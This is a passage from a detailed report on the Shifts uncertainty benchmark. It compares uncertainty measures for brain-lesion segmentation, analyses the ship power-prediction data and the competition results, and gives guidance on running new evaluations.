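| Basel (162) | UNET | 70% | 67% |
| | nnU-Net | 60% | 59% |

The new measure has a small advantage for UNET and none for nnU-Net, and the published confidence intervals overlap throughout. A team with a good network can reasonably use average voxel entropy to flag doubtful lesions. (These figures are for the version of the measure in which each member has its own probability threshold. Using the ensemble's threshold for every member gives similar results.)

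### Uncertainty about a whole scan

The choice of measure matters much more for a whole scan. Patient structural uncertainty uses the same formula but compares everything the ensemble marked as lesion with everything each member marked. To test it, Molchanova and colleagues ranked patients by uncertainty and, starting with the most uncertain, replaced their Dice scores with a perfect score one at a time. The next table gives the results for nnU-Net on the same scale as before. The last column is the correlation between patient structural uncertainty and Dice, where −1 would be ideal.

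| Test scans | Patient structural uncertainty | Average over lesions | Average voxel entropy | Correlation with Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts, matched | 73% | 36% | −34% | −0.74 |
| Shifts, shifted | 84% | 34% | −54% | −0.84 |
| Basel | 87% | 32% | −57% | −0.87 |
| Blood vessel disease | 84% | 58% | −22% | −0.46 |

Average voxel entropy is worse than chance at identifying poorly segmented scans, so a hospital that used it to choose scans for review would tend to pick the ones the model segmented better. Lesion volume is again the reason. Patients with many lesions have many uncertain edges, which raise their average entropy, but they also tend to have high Dice scores.

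Patient structural uncertainty does much better, including on shifted data. It also flagged two failures that Molchanova and colleagues show as examples: a scan with an unusually large lesion and one from which processing had failed to remove the skull. The score doesn't identify the cause of a failure, so someone still has to look at the scan.

Lesion volume may account for part of this success too. The measure is usually lower for patients with more lesion tissue, because a one-voxel disagreement along the edges changes the IoU less when the lesions are large. Edge errors also lower Dice less when the lesions are large. Ranking patients by lesion volume alone might therefore do quite well on this test. Researchers could check this by replacing Dice with nDSC and adding predicted lesion volume as a rival score.

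### Soft Dice Confidence

Patient structural uncertainty needs several networks. Soft Dice Confidence, which Borges and colleagues proposed, needs only one map of probabilities, from either a single network or an ensemble's average. It replaces the experts' labels in the Dice formula with the model's own probabilities:

SDC = 2 Σ pⱼŷⱼ / Σ (pⱼ + ŷⱼ)

For each voxel j, pⱼ is the probability of lesion, and ŷⱼ is 1 if the model marked it as lesion and 0 otherwise. The result estimates the Dice score the outline would get. Healthy voxels with a probability near zero add almost nothing, so the large, easy background has little influence.

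The next table uses three invented scans to compare it with the average confidence over a brain of 1.3 million voxels. Confidence is the probability the model gave to the label it chose.

| Scan | Voxels marked | Average probability inside | Sum of probabilities outside | SDC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few lesions, clear | 1,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.9998 |
| Few lesions, doubtful | 1,000 | 0.6 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.9994 |
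| Many lesions, clear | 10,000 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.9985 |

Average confidence ranks the third scan below the doubtful one only because the third scan has more lesion tissue. Molchanova and colleagues found the same failure with average entropy. SDC gives both clear scans the same score.

Other researchers have tried to fix the problems with averaging instead. Borges and colleagues describe two methods by Kahl and colleagues. One averages only the most uncertain voxels, with a cut-off based on the usual share of marked voxels. The other adds up the uncertainty in the most uncertain small block of the image.

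The best possible confidence score would be the expected Dice of the outline, but calculating it exactly means considering every possible set of labels. Borges and colleagues prove that SDC closely approximates it if the voxels' labels are independent of each other given the scan. The relative error is at most about 0.17 divided by the sum of the marked voxels' probabilities, at least over the range they checked. The error is therefore below 1% once the sum exceeds about 17, and a typical shifted scan, even with only 2.7 ml of lesions, has a far larger sum.

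Independence is the less realistic assumption, because the voxels of a doubtful lesion tend to be all real or all false. Suppose a model marks a single lesion of 1,000 voxels, each with a probability of 0.6. The SDC is 0.75, which is about the expected Dice if the voxels are independent. If they are all real or all false, the expected Dice is only 0.6. Overconfident probabilities also inflate SDC, and they are a particular risk at an unfamiliar hospital.

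Borges and colleagues report that SDC outperformed earlier scores on six medical imaging tasks, three of which they also tested under distribution shift. They considered only scores that use a single probability map, so they did not test patient structural uncertainty. A team that already has an ensemble could calculate both scores from the same predictions on the Ljubljana scans. The comparison would need the same control for lesion volume, because SDC estimates ordinary Dice, which is biased towards patients with more lesions.

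## Estimating a cargo ship's power use

In the ship task, a model estimates the power at a cargo ship's main engine shaft for a given minute. An operator can use an engine model to convert that power into fuel use, then compare routes and speeds before the ship sails. If the estimate for heavy weather is too low, a route-planning program may send the ship into a storm where it burns far more fuel than planned or can't keep its speed. Owners also use power models to decide when to clean the hull.

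ISO 19030, a standard for measuring ship performance, depends on a reference model built from towing-tank tests, sea trials or flow simulations. Tsompopoulou, Athanassopoulos and colleagues at DeepSea argue in *On the Evaluation of Uncertainty of AI models for Ship Powering* (2022) that the standard is reliable only in good weather and steady conditions. A model that learns from a ship's own records could cover bad weather too, but nothing guarantees its accuracy there.

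### What the model receives

According to the Shifts Project's *Track 2*, the competition's page for this task, sensors on one merchant ship took readings every minute over four years, and the organisers added weather data from an outside provider. Tsompopoulou and colleagues list eleven inputs:

| Input | Why it matters for power |
|---|---|
| Speed through the water | Water resistance rises steeply with speed |
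| Draught at the bow and at the stern | A deeper hull pushes more water aside, and the difference between the two gives the ship's tilt |
| Acceleration | Speeding up takes extra power |
| Apparent wind: speed, and components along and across the ship | Wind pushes on the hull and superstructure |
| Current: components along and across the ship | Describes how the water moves relative to the ship |
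| Combined height of wind waves and swell | Waves add resistance |
| Time since the last dry-dock cleaning | Marine growth roughens the hull and propeller |

*Wild-Tab* (2023), a collection of tabular tests that reuses the ship data, counts ten inputs, while *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* counts eleven, so it helps to check which columns each model used before comparing their scores.

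As a rule of thumb, power rises with the cube of speed, so sailing 10% faster takes about 33% more power. This also makes the estimate sensitive to errors in the speed sensor. If the sensor drifts until it reads 3% too low, the ship will seem to need about 9% more power at any given speed reading. The draughts come from noon reports, which the crew usually files once a day, so the values can be hours old when the model uses them.

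### How the organisers divided the records

The canonical partition separates the records by time and true wind speed. The table uses the boundaries that Tsompopoulou and colleagues give for their synthetic data, which they planned to distribute through the Shifts competition. The matched and shifted parts of each test set are equal in size, so each part's record count is half the published total.

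| Set | Period | True wind speed | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | First 39.4 months after a dry-dock cleaning | Up to 19 knots | 530,706 |
| Development, matched | Same | Same | 18,368 |
| Development, shifted | 6.6 later months | 19 to 26 knots | 18,368 |
| Evaluation, matched | Same as training | Same as training | 47,227 |
| Evaluation, shifted | Most recent 18 months | 19 to 40 knots | 47,227 |

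Nineteen knots is about 35 km/h, and 40 knots is about 74 km/h. The three periods add up to 64 months, not four years, so the time boundaries in the released data may differ somewhat.

Every shifted record is both later and windier than the training data, so a rise in error can't be attributed to either wind or time alone. In the weather task, a rise could be partly attributed to season or climate. Two more test sets would separate the two effects here, one with strong winds from the early months and one with light winds from the late months. According to Clean Shipping International's *FREE AI BENCHMARKING TO HELP SHIPPING COMPANIES IN ENVIRONMENTAL COMPLIANCE*, researchers were to receive the full vessel data after the competition, which should make building these sets possible.

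As with the weather data, a random split could inflate the matched scores. If the organisers drew the matched test records minute by minute, about 89% of the minutes next to each one are in the training set. The time since cleaning also almost identifies the date, so a flexible model could use it to find the neighbouring minutes and copy their power values. The baseline networks are probably too small to do this, with two hidden layers of 50 and 20 units and 1,662 adjustable values for half a million records. A model with thousands of decision trees could gain much more from these neighbouring records.

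### Changed inputs and a changed relation

Stronger wind mainly changes the inputs. The physics linking wind to resistance is the same at 30 knots as at 15, but the training data have no examples above 19. To a lesser extent, stronger wind also changes how the recorded inputs relate to power use, because the organisers use wind speed as a stand-in for parts of the sea state that the data leave out. Two seas with the same wave height can slow a ship by different amounts, and the model lacks the data to distinguish them.

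The relation between inputs and power changes over time. A fouled hull needs more power at the same speed and in the same weather. The model receives the time since the last cleaning, so it can learn the regular part of this trend, but in the shifted data it has to extend the trend to values outside its training data. Fouling also depends on where a ship has been and how long it has lain idle, which the time since cleaning doesn't show. The Shifts Project also lists sensor drift, water temperature and salinity, all of which can alter the power that goes with a given set of readings.

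The hull was not cleaned during the period that Tsompopoulou and colleagues cover. Time since cleaning therefore increases steadily with the date, and a model cannot distinguish growth on the hull from a slowly drifting sensor. A second cleaning would have helped tell the two apart, because it would have removed the growth without affecting the sensor.

### A synthetic ship with known answers

For the synthetic version, the organisers kept the real inputs and replaced the measured power with values from a physics model. Tsompopoulou and colleagues describe how theirs works:

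1. It calculates the resistance of the hull in calm water from speed, draught and tilt.
2. It adds the resistance from wind and waves.
3. It increases the drag and worsens the propeller's performance according to the time since the last cleaning.
4. It finds the point at which the propeller's thrust balances the total resistance, and from that the shaft power.

They then add two random noise terms to the power. The first has a standard deviation of 2.5% of the power, to imitate a torque meter that becomes less accurate under load. The second has a standard deviation of 25 kW per knot of true wind.

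In the synthetic data, the relation between the inputs and the noise-free power never changes, because hull fouling follows a fixed formula and no sensor drifts. The shift is therefore almost entirely in the inputs, whereas in the real data the relation between inputs and power changes too.

Researchers can also compare a model with the true answer, which real data never allow. Tsompopoulou and colleagues plotted the power that an ensemble of ten networks predicted at different speeds under several winds. The ensemble's estimates agreed well with the truth in winds of up to 16 knots, and its data uncertainty closely followed the noise they had added. But in a head wind of 33 knots, the ensemble clearly underestimated the power needed at high speed, and the truth lay outside even its band of three standard deviations. Such a confident underestimate is dangerous in a storm. It is also hard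 to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that uncertainty can be used to assess a model after deployment without the true values.

The organisers drew 2.5 million extra sets of inputs to cover conditions the ship never met, choosing each input independently and uniformly at random from a fixed range. This sampling fills a larger region than the convex hull of possible conditions, which is how The Shifts Project describes it, and may include combinations that no ship would meet. A score on these data is a good test of whether a model has separated the effects of speed and weather, but it doesn't estimate the average error on a voyage.

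### Baselines on the real data

The standard baseline is an ensemble of ten dropout networks, each run ten times per input, with total variance as the uncertainty score. The organisers stopped training when the error on matched development data no longer improved, without using the shifted data to decide.

Of the four methods compared earlier on the real data, the ensemble of dropout networks had the best R-AUC, 15% below a single network's (calculated from the published scores). By the half-mean-error check, the root mean square error (RMSE) was at least 1,480 kW for the single network and 1,360 kW for the ensemble, unless their rankings were worse than chance. The limit for an acceptable error is 500 kW, so even the best baseline made many large errors.

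Adding physics has helped a little. Hammoudeh, at the University of Mons, combined physical formulas with an ensemble of dropout networks and improved on the best earlier results by 2.3% in R-AUC and 3.4% in RMSE on shifted data. The combination beat the formulas alone by 17.7% in shifted RMSE, which implies that the formulas did about 17% worse than the best earlier model on that measure. Because the formulas need no training examples of strong wind, their weaker result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in things they leave out, although a more detailed physical model might do better. *Physics-guided Neural Network-based Shaft Power Prediction for Vessels* (2025) similarly uses calm-water, wind and wave resistance to guide a network's training.

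### Which errors the uncertainty scores find

Tsompopoulou and colleagues publish separate scores for matched and shifted synthetic data, so the half-mean-error check can show how well uncertainty ranks the errors in each. The table gives the results for their ensemble of ten ordinary networks. The third and fifth columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Set | RMSE (kW) | Half the mean squared error (10⁵ kW²) | R-AUC (10⁵ kW²) | Reduction from ranking | F1-AUC |
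|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, matched | 572 | 1.64 | 1.12 | 31% | 0.595 |
| Development, shifted | 691 | 2.39 | 2.06 | 14% | 0.499 |
| Evaluation, matched | 574 | 1.65 | 1.11 | 33% | 0.597 |
| Evaluation, shifted | 732 | 2.68 | 2.18 | 19% | 0.505 |

They also tested ten networks trained with variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Its scores were within 2% of these on every measure. (Their text describes the F1 curve as keeping the most uncertain predictions. Their F1-AUC values are above the level for random scores, so they probably kept the least uncertain ones, as in the 2021 definition.)

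The added wind noise can explain much of why ranking records by uncertainty looks about half as effective on shifted data. The noise ranges from 0 to 475 kW on matched data, so a model that estimates it correctly can easily separate noisy records from quiet ones. On the shifted development data it ranges only from 475 to 650 kW, which leaves much less to rank. Suppose wind noise were a model's only source of error, the model estimated its size exactly, and wind speeds were spread evenly over each range. Ranking would then reduce the model's R-AUC by 50% on matched data, 10% on the shifted development data and 23% on the shifted evaluation data. The ensemble's reductions follow the same pattern, so they are weak evidence that its uncertainty scores get worse under shift.

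Noise may also account for most of the rise in error. The size of the errors suggests that Tsompopoulou and colleagues measured them against the noisy power values. If so, the wind noise adds at least 225,000 kW² to the mean squared error on shifted data, compared with about 75,000 kW² on matched data with evenly spread wind speeds. The difference is roughly three quarters of the rise in squared error on the evaluation set and all of it on the development set. Scoring the same predictions against the noise-free values would show how much the models got worse.

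On the real data, the gap between matched and shifted RMSE is 664 kW for an ensemble of ten networks, compared with 158 kW here. We would expect a larger gap if the real relation between inputs and power changes over time. The comparison is uncertain, however, because the two papers may not describe the same ship. Tsompopoulou and colleagues list a 292-metre bulk carrier with a maximum engine power of 16,860 kW, yet their example of noise uses a power of 40,000 kW.

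### What one ship can show about other ships

The data come from one ship, and none of the inputs describes its hull, propeller or engine. A model trained on them therefore can't adjust its estimates for a ship of another shape. Even the physics model needs different formulas for slender ships, such as container ships, and bulky ones, such as tankers. For another ship, the benchmark can only help an operator choose a method for training a new model on that ship's records.

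The evidence for that choice is also limited. The 47,227 shifted evaluation records, at one per minute, cover about 33 days of sailing. Strong winds tend to last for hours or days, so the records probably come from a few dozen spells of bad weather at most, all within one history of fouling. A method could do well because it happened to suit those spells. Repeating the comparison with whole spells left out, instead of single minutes, would give a more realistic margin of error.

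Shivani Tomar of IBM Research, whose team won the competition's ship track, raised a related objection in DeepSea's *IBM Research Dublin, winner of the Shifts Challenge 2023* (2023). She considered the benchmark useful but said it tested only one extreme split and that several would be better. More splits of the same data would show whether a method's advantage depends on the particular wind or time boundaries, but testing whether it carries over to other ships would require records from those ships, preferably of different types and cleaned at different times.

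## What the two competitions showed

The organisers have run two competitions on Shifts, one in 2021 on the first three tasks and one launched in 2022 on the other two. In 2021, the winners' R-AUC was 15% below the baseline's in the weather track and 76% below it in the vehicle track, while nobody beat the baseline in translation. The vehicle entrants' published scores show that almost all of the two best teams' improvement came from better predictions of where vehicles would go. Their uncertainty scores ranked errors about as well as the baseline's.

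### Rules and participation in 2021

The development phase began on 20 July 2021, when participants received the labelled training and development sets. On 17 October, Yandex Research released the evaluation inputs without the true answers or the metadata, so entrants had no labels showing which examples had shifted. They had until 7 November to tune their models and submit. Yandex's launch post gave the deadline as 31 October, so the organisers seem to have added a week. The organisers then checked that the top entries followed the rules, and announced the results on 30 November. Each track offered prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000.

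Bondarenko writes that entrants in the weather track could use the development set to estimate how good a finished model was, but not to train a model or validate it during training. Malinin and colleagues state that the competition used the canonical partition. The competition's page for the vehicle task puts Tel Aviv in the development set and Innopolis in the evaluation set, which is the reverse of that partition. But the baseline's R-AUC on the contest leaderboard matches the one in the 2021 paper, so the page is probably out of date.

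The organisers ranked entries by R-AUC on matched and shifted data together. According to Yandex, the error measure was squared error for weather and cNLL, a likelihood-based error, for vehicle motion. For translation, it was presumably 100 minus expected GLEU, as in the organisers' paper. The weather and vehicle leaderboards also showed F1-AUC, F1 at 95% retention and ROC-AUC, but these did not affect the ranking. An entrant could therefore win without being able to detect shifted data, although the organisers had named such detection as one of the contest's goals.

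According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, 50 participants from 13 countries took part in the development phase across all three tracks, and 17 teams and individuals went on to the evaluation phase. Bondarenko counts 73 submissions in the evaluation phase of the weather track, including the baseline. Even if all 17 entrants competed in that track, they averaged more than four submissions each. Entrants who submit several versions are ranked by their best score on the evaluation set, so the winning scores are probably slightly better than the same methods would achieve on new data.

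### The weather entries

The baseline, the ensemble of ten CatBoost models, came 55th out of the 73 submissions. The table gives the best submission from each of the three winning teams, and the last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Place | Team | Submission | R-AUC | Improvement on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bond005 (Ivan Bondarenko) | SNN Ens U MT Np SpecFE | 1.141 | 14.6% |
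| 2 | CabbeanWeather (Stepan Andreev, Andrey Elnikov) | Steel box v2 | 1.158 | 13.3% |
| 3 | KDDI Research (Ryoichi Kojima and colleagues) | more seed ens | 1.159 | 13.2% |
| | Organisers' baseline | Ten CatBoost models | 1.335 | |

The name of the KDDI submission suggests an ensemble with extra random seeds. Bondarenko's method is an ensemble of 20 neural networks, each with 18 hidden layers. Each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the temperature, and the ensemble's uncertainty combines this predicted noise with the disagreement between networks. Each network used a different split of the training data into training and validation sets, so the networks differed in their data as well as their starting weights.

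The networks also learned the easier task of distinguishing broad classes of temperature after the twelfth layer, and only the last six layers were reserved for predicting the exact value. Bondarenko expected this to push the earlier layers towards more general features. In his best version, the easier task used contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent records of the same class more similarly than records of different classes.

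He submitted three versions, which took the top three places on the leaderboard before the organisers awarded one place per team. They show the effect of two of his choices:

| Version | R-AUC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1.1406 |
| Without sorting each feature into bins | 1.1415 |
| Without bins, and with ordinary classification instead of contrastive learning | 1.1533 |

Sorting the features into bins made almost no difference, and contrastive learning improved the score by about 1%. Together they account for less than 7% of the improvement over the baseline. The rest came from things all three versions share, such as the depth of the networks, the size of the ensemble and the different training divisions. Bondarenko doesn't report a score for a single network, so his results can't show how much the ensemble contributed.

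The organisers' own ensemble of FT-Transformers, a standard neural network for tables, had an R-AUC of 1.168. Replacing boosted trees with this ensemble was therefore enough to achieve about 86% of Bondarenko's improvement. Ensembling lowered the R-AUC of an FT-Transformer by 16%. If it helped Bondarenko's networks by the same proportion, one of them alone would have scored about 1.35, slightly worse than the ten CatBoost models. His win is therefore good evidence for using ensembles of neural networks on this task, but weak evidence that his network design was better than others.

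Bondarenko's forecasts were more accurate than the baseline's, at least on the development set. His retention curve there is lower at every point, including full retention, where its height equals the mean squared error. He doesn't give the value of that error, so readers can't tell how much of his improvement came from more accurate forecasts and how much from better ranking of them by uncertainty. He finds the result encouraging for deep learning on tabular data in general, but he calls that conclusion too optimistic until researchers have tested it on more datasets.

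The order of the three winning teams means little, because first and third place are 1.6% apart. By comparison, switching the CatBoost baseline from one standard uncertainty measure to another changed its R-AUC by about 4% on the development set, with the same forecasts. The organisers' combination of FT-Transformer and CatBoost ensembles scored 1.151, which would have placed second.

### The vehicle motion entries

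The three placed teams used quite different methods, and only the third-placed team reports using an ensemble.

*Transformer based trajectory prediction* (Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer, 2021) describes the winning entry, from a team called SBTeam. The team used a single large network that starts with a vision transformer, which divides a picture of the scene into patches and relates every patch to every other. The network makes five copies of the resulting description and adds different random numbers to each, so that they can develop into different paths. A second transformer turns the copies into five paths, each with a confidence.

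Postnikov and colleagues trained the network with a loss that differed only by a constant from cNLL, the competition's error measure. They added an output for uncertainty and trained it to predict that error for each scene. Ranking predictions by expected error gives the lowest expected R-AUC, so this output was trained on very nearly the quantity that the competition rewarded. Training took seven days on two V100 graphics processors.

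Alexey Pustynnikov and Dmitry Eremeev came second with the entry they describe in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*. They represented the scene as a graph of lanes, crossings and the recorded movements of nearby road users, within a 120-metre square around the vehicle. Unlike the organisers' grid, the graph includes the path each vehicle has already taken. They also trained their path predictor on cNLL, using half the data and one consumer graphics card.

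Their uncertainty score came from a separate network with a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), one of the distance-aware methods. The network converts a scene into features. The score is the variance of the Gaussian process at those features, and it is higher for unfamiliar scenes. It does not depend on the five predicted paths.

The third-placed team, from the group NTU_CMLab_Mira, stayed closest to the baseline. In *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*, Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain that they started from behavioural cloning (BC), replaced its image network, added a self-attention layer and included the distance between predicted and true positions in the training loss. They then used Robust Imitative Planning, the method used for the baselines, to combine several networks. They scored each path with a worst-case rule, which relies on the least confident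 network, instead of averaging the networks' scores.

The organisers also listed Home, an entry by Thomas Gilles and four colleagues, as an "unranked notable solution", without saying why it was unranked. The same researchers later tested two recent prediction methods on four driving datasets, including Shifts (Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues, 2022, *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction*). They used a new method of estimating uncertainty to improve performance across datasets. That uncertainty method may not be the one they entered in the competition.

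### Better paths or better uncertainty scores

Postnikov et al. and Tseng et al. published leaderboard scores that include the mean cNLL, so the half-mean-error check can be applied to every entry. The last column, calculated from those scores, gives the reduction in R-AUC compared with ranking the same predictions at random.

| Entry | R-AUC | cNLL | minADE (m) | Weighted ADE (m) | Reduction from ranking |
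|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBTeam (1st) | 2.57 | 15.7 | 0.53 | 1.85 | 67% |
| Alexey and Dmitry (2nd) | 2.62 | 15.6 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 66% |
| Home (unranked) | 3.45 | 24.6 | 0.54 | – | 72% |
| NTU_CMLab_Mira (3rd) | 8.64 | 61.9 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 72% |
| Baseline, five BC networks | 10.57 | 65.1 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 68% |

The winning entry's R-AUC and cNLL were both 76% below the baseline's. The top two entries' uncertainty scores ranked their errors no better than the baseline's did. Home and NTU_CMLab_Mira ranked their errors most effectively but finished behind those two because their predicted paths were less accurate.

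These percentages are only a rough guide to the quality of the uncertainty scores, because the largest possible reduction depends on how unevenly a model's errors are spread. The difference between 66% and 72% could therefore be due to the spread of the errors as much as the quality of the scores, but it is too small to change the main result, because accuracy alone accounts for the fourfold difference between the baseline and the top two.

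Postnikov and colleagues note that the second-placed entry predicted paths slightly better than theirs, and they attribute their win to more reliable uncertainty scores. The table supports this, but they won by only 1.8% in R-AUC. Neither team reports results from repeated training runs, so another random seed might have reversed the order.

The third-placed entry reduced R-AUC by 18% from the baseline but cNLL by only 5%, so most of its improvement came from ranking. The cause could be the worst-case rule, the number of networks or the new design of each network. Tseng and colleagues tested only how their changes to the network affected prediction error. The table gives some of their results for single networks, measured by average distance error.

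| Network | Matched | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| BC baseline, as they retrained it | 1.632 | 1.519 |
| With a new image network (NFNet18) | 1.225 | 1.300 |
| With NFNet18 and self-attention | 1.174 | 1.325 |
| With NFNet18, self-attention and the distance terms | 1.139 | 1.227 |

The new image network made most of the difference. Self-attention alone helped on matched data but made the error on shifted data slightly worse. In total, the error fell by 30% on matched data and 19% on shifted data, so the changes improved performance on familiar data more than they improved robustness. (Tseng and colleagues describe 27,036 training scenes and 9,569 test scenes. Those are the sizes of the matched and shifted development sets, so the figures most likely describe the two columns of this table.)

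The final entry improved much less on the organisers' ensemble, by 6% in weighted ADE. The retrained baseline may have been weaker than the organisers' version, in which case the single-network results exaggerate the benefit of the changes.

Pustynnikov and Eremeev provide a cleaner test. They compared two versions of their path predictor, one with a simple final part and one with a transformer, apparently using the same uncertainty network for both. The transformer lowered cNLL from 17.0 to 15.6 and R-AUC from 2.94 to 2.62. If the uncertainty scores were identical, better paths caused the entire 11% improvement in R-AUC. Even the simpler version's R-AUC was 72% below that of the organisers' baseline, so the transformer explains little of their lead.

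They also conclude that their model can detect unfamiliar examples. Their results don't directly support this, because they show only that high uncertainty goes with high cNLL. The baselines' scores could also be used to find errors, yet they didn't help detect the new cities.

### Why single networks beat ensembles

The organisers' best ensemble had an R-AUC of 9.39, where lower is better. Pustynnikov and Eremeev scored 2.62 with one network and a second for uncertainty. A better model clearly helped far more here than additional copies of a weak one.

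The top two teams used very different inputs and uncertainty scores, but both trained a network to produce five paths together and judged the set by cNLL, which rewards covering different turns. The BC baseline instead samples single paths and keeps the five that score highest, which may leave no path for a less likely turn. Tseng and colleagues kept this procedure, and their cNLL stayed close to the baseline's.

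Training for five paths at once is therefore a likely cause of the large gap. Researchers could test this by keeping the baseline's image network but training it with cNLL to output five paths. If cNLL fell to around 16, the transformers and the graph input would have contributed very little.

### The ranking depended on the error measure

The vehicle track originally ranked entries by an R-AUC calculated from weighted ADE. According to the competition's page, the organisers replaced this with cNLL because weighted ADE works poorly when a vehicle could take several paths, as in the T-junction example.

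The change probably determined the order of the winners. Ranked by weighted ADE alone, the placed entries finish in reverse order, with NTU_CMLab_Mira first at 1.02 metres and SBTeam last at 1.85. The baseline, at 1.08 metres, beats the teams that placed first and second. R-AUC also depends on the uncertainty scores, so the order under the original rule could have differed from both, but SBTeam would have been at a disadvantage because its mean error was 71% higher than the baseline's.

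The organisers had good reasons for the change, and the top two entries are also far better than the baseline on minADE, which scores only the closest path. But SBTeam's high weighted ADE means it assigned substantial confidence to paths far from the true one, which cNLL hardly penalises as long as another path is close. A planner that has to avoid all five predicted paths might brake for vehicles that would never have crossed its route, so the winning entry isn't necessarily the best one to put in a car.

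The organisers also invited researchers to propose additional metrics in short papers, and planned to decide on them on 16 October, the day before the evaluation phase began.

### No winner in translation

Yandex Research announced that the translation track had no winners because no solution beat the organisers' baseline, the ensemble of three Transformer-Big models. Its two accounts of the results don't explain why none did, and they don't give the number of translation entries or their scores. Many teams may have tried and failed, or only a few may have entered, so the result is only weak evidence of how hard the baseline is to beat.

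### The 2022 competition

The Shifts Project's *Shifts Challenge 2022* (2022) announced a second competition, with one track for brain lesions and one for ship power. Like the first competition, it had a development phase and an evaluation phase and used R-AUC to rank entries.

The lesion track had a stricter test than the 2021 tracks. In 2021, entrants received the evaluation inputs and ran their own models on them. For the lesion track, they packaged their software in a Docker container, which holds a program and everything it needs to run. The organisers could then run it on private scans from Lausanne that entrants could not study in advance. The Shifts page for the track lists the matched evaluation scans in the public download and describes the Lausanne scans as the data for evaluating submissions, so the final ranking probably used only shifted data. The 2021 ranking used both shifted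 and matched data.

The baseline described on that page is an ensemble of three UNET networks. The ensembles in the organisers' 2022 paper have five networks, so a team's competition result should not be compared with the paper's scores as if both used the same baseline.

The Shifts Project counts 282 participants in total. The lesion track received 51 submissions in the first phase and 85 in the second, while the ship track received 42 and then 15. A team could submit several times, so each phase probably had fewer teams than submissions. IBM Research Dublin, which DeepSea names as the winner of the ship track, competed against at most 14 other submissions in the second phase.

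Web searches found no final leaderboard for either track, so it is unclear how far the winners improved on the baselines or which methods did best on the lesion scans.

### Separating the causes of a better score

A team can lower its R-AUC with a stronger single model, more ensemble members or a better uncertainty score. The prizes depended only on the total score, so entrants had good reason to change all three at once. The published experiments by Pustynnikov and Eremeev and by Tseng and colleagues test changes to the model. Bondarenko's experiments test changes to the networks in an ensemble of fixed size. None of the three papers compares a single network with an ensemble of the same networks, or two uncertainty scores on the same predictions.

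The missing comparison of uncertainty scores in the vehicle track would take little work. Each entry consists of predicted paths and one uncertainty score per prediction, and the organisers published the true paths after the contest. Anyone with the submission files could rank SBTeam's paths by the other team's SNGP scores, and the other team's paths by SBTeam's scores. If SBTeam's scores gave a lower R-AUC with both sets of paths, they would be better at finding errors in general. If each team's scores worked best with its own paths, part of their value would come from being fitted to one model's weaknesses. That seems more likely for SBTeam's score, which was trained to predict its own network's errors, than for the SNGP score, which measures how unusual a scene is.

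To measure the effect of an ensemble, a researcher would have to train the winning networks again with several seeds. The comparison should account for computing time, because five copies of SBTeam's network would take about 35 days to train on the two processors the team used, and that time could go towards training one larger network instead.

The competition scores also don't separate matched from shifted data, but the published figures show that the top two teams in the vehicle track improved in the new cities and not only in Moscow, where about 80% of the evaluated vehicles are. A single BC network has a mean cNLL of 98.8 in the new cities. SBTeam's mean over all vehicles is 15.7, so even with no errors in Moscow, its mean in the new cities could be at most about 78. SBTeam therefore did at least a fifth better there by this measure, and probably much more, since no model is perfect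 in Moscow. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the gap between Moscow and the new cities also narrowed in proportion to the total error. Measuring that would take separate scores for the two groups, which the organisers can still calculate from the original submissions.

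## How to run a new evaluation and judge a published score

Both competitions are over, so anyone testing a new method on Shifts has to follow the rules without an organiser checking. The test can be stricter for tasks whose evaluation answers are hidden than for those whose answers are public.

### Access and licences in 2026

| Data | Terms | Evaluation answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Public since the 2021 contest |
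| Translation | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 for the Russian text; Reddit's own terms for the comments | Public since the 2021 contest |
| Vehicle motion | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Public since the 2021 contest |
| Lesions, Part 1 (52 scans from Rennes, Bordeaux and Lyon) | Data agreement | Included |
| Lesions, Part 2 (46 scans from Best and Ljubljana) | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Included |
| Lesions, Lausanne (74 scans) | Never released | Hidden |
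| Ship power | Open download, 91.1 MB | Restricted, according to a 2025 paper |

CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 is a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial use if users credit the source and share adapted versions under the same licence. Shifts Challenge's 2021 repository page, *Shifts Challege* (original spelling), gives the terms for the first three tasks and links to the downloads. A copy of the page is online in 2026, but some of its links may no longer work.

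The lesion scans are on Zenodo, a research archive. *Shifts Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation Dataset Part 1* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) contains the French scans and has restricted access, while *Shifts Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation Dataset Part 2* (2022), by the same group, is open. To get Part 1, researchers must give their name, institutional address and purpose, and accept the terms of OFSEP, the French multiple sclerosis registry. The agreement lasts three years, after which they must delete the scans or ask for an extension. It forbids commercial use and passing the scans on, even to a colleague who hasn't signed. Researchers may share a trained model only if nobody could deduce information about individual patients from it, so they should check this before promising to publish one.

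Part 2 alone is not enough for a standard evaluation. It contains only 10 of the 33 training scans, and a model trained on those 10 can't be compared fairly with the published baselines.

Shifts Challenge's *Submission instructions* require a Docker container, which the organisers run on the Lausanne scans and the hidden ship records. The instructions are still online in 2026, but it is unclear whether the server accepts new entries, so it is worth asking before building a container. Clean Shipping International reported that researchers would get the full ship data after the contest, but *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* still described the ship test set as restricted in 2025. Its researchers chose their models on the matched development records and tested them on the shifted ones. This is a sensible substitute, but the shift is milder than in the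 official evaluation set.

The ship dataset also exists in two versions with the same date and description, so a study should name the version of *Shifts Marine Cargo Vessel Power Consumption Prediction Dataset* (2022) it used.

### The order of work

1. **Check the partition.** Compare the numbers of records and features with the published ones. For cloud and precipitation there is a further check that needs no model: always predicting the most common class should be right for 37.9% of the matched evaluation records and 30.0% of the shifted ones.
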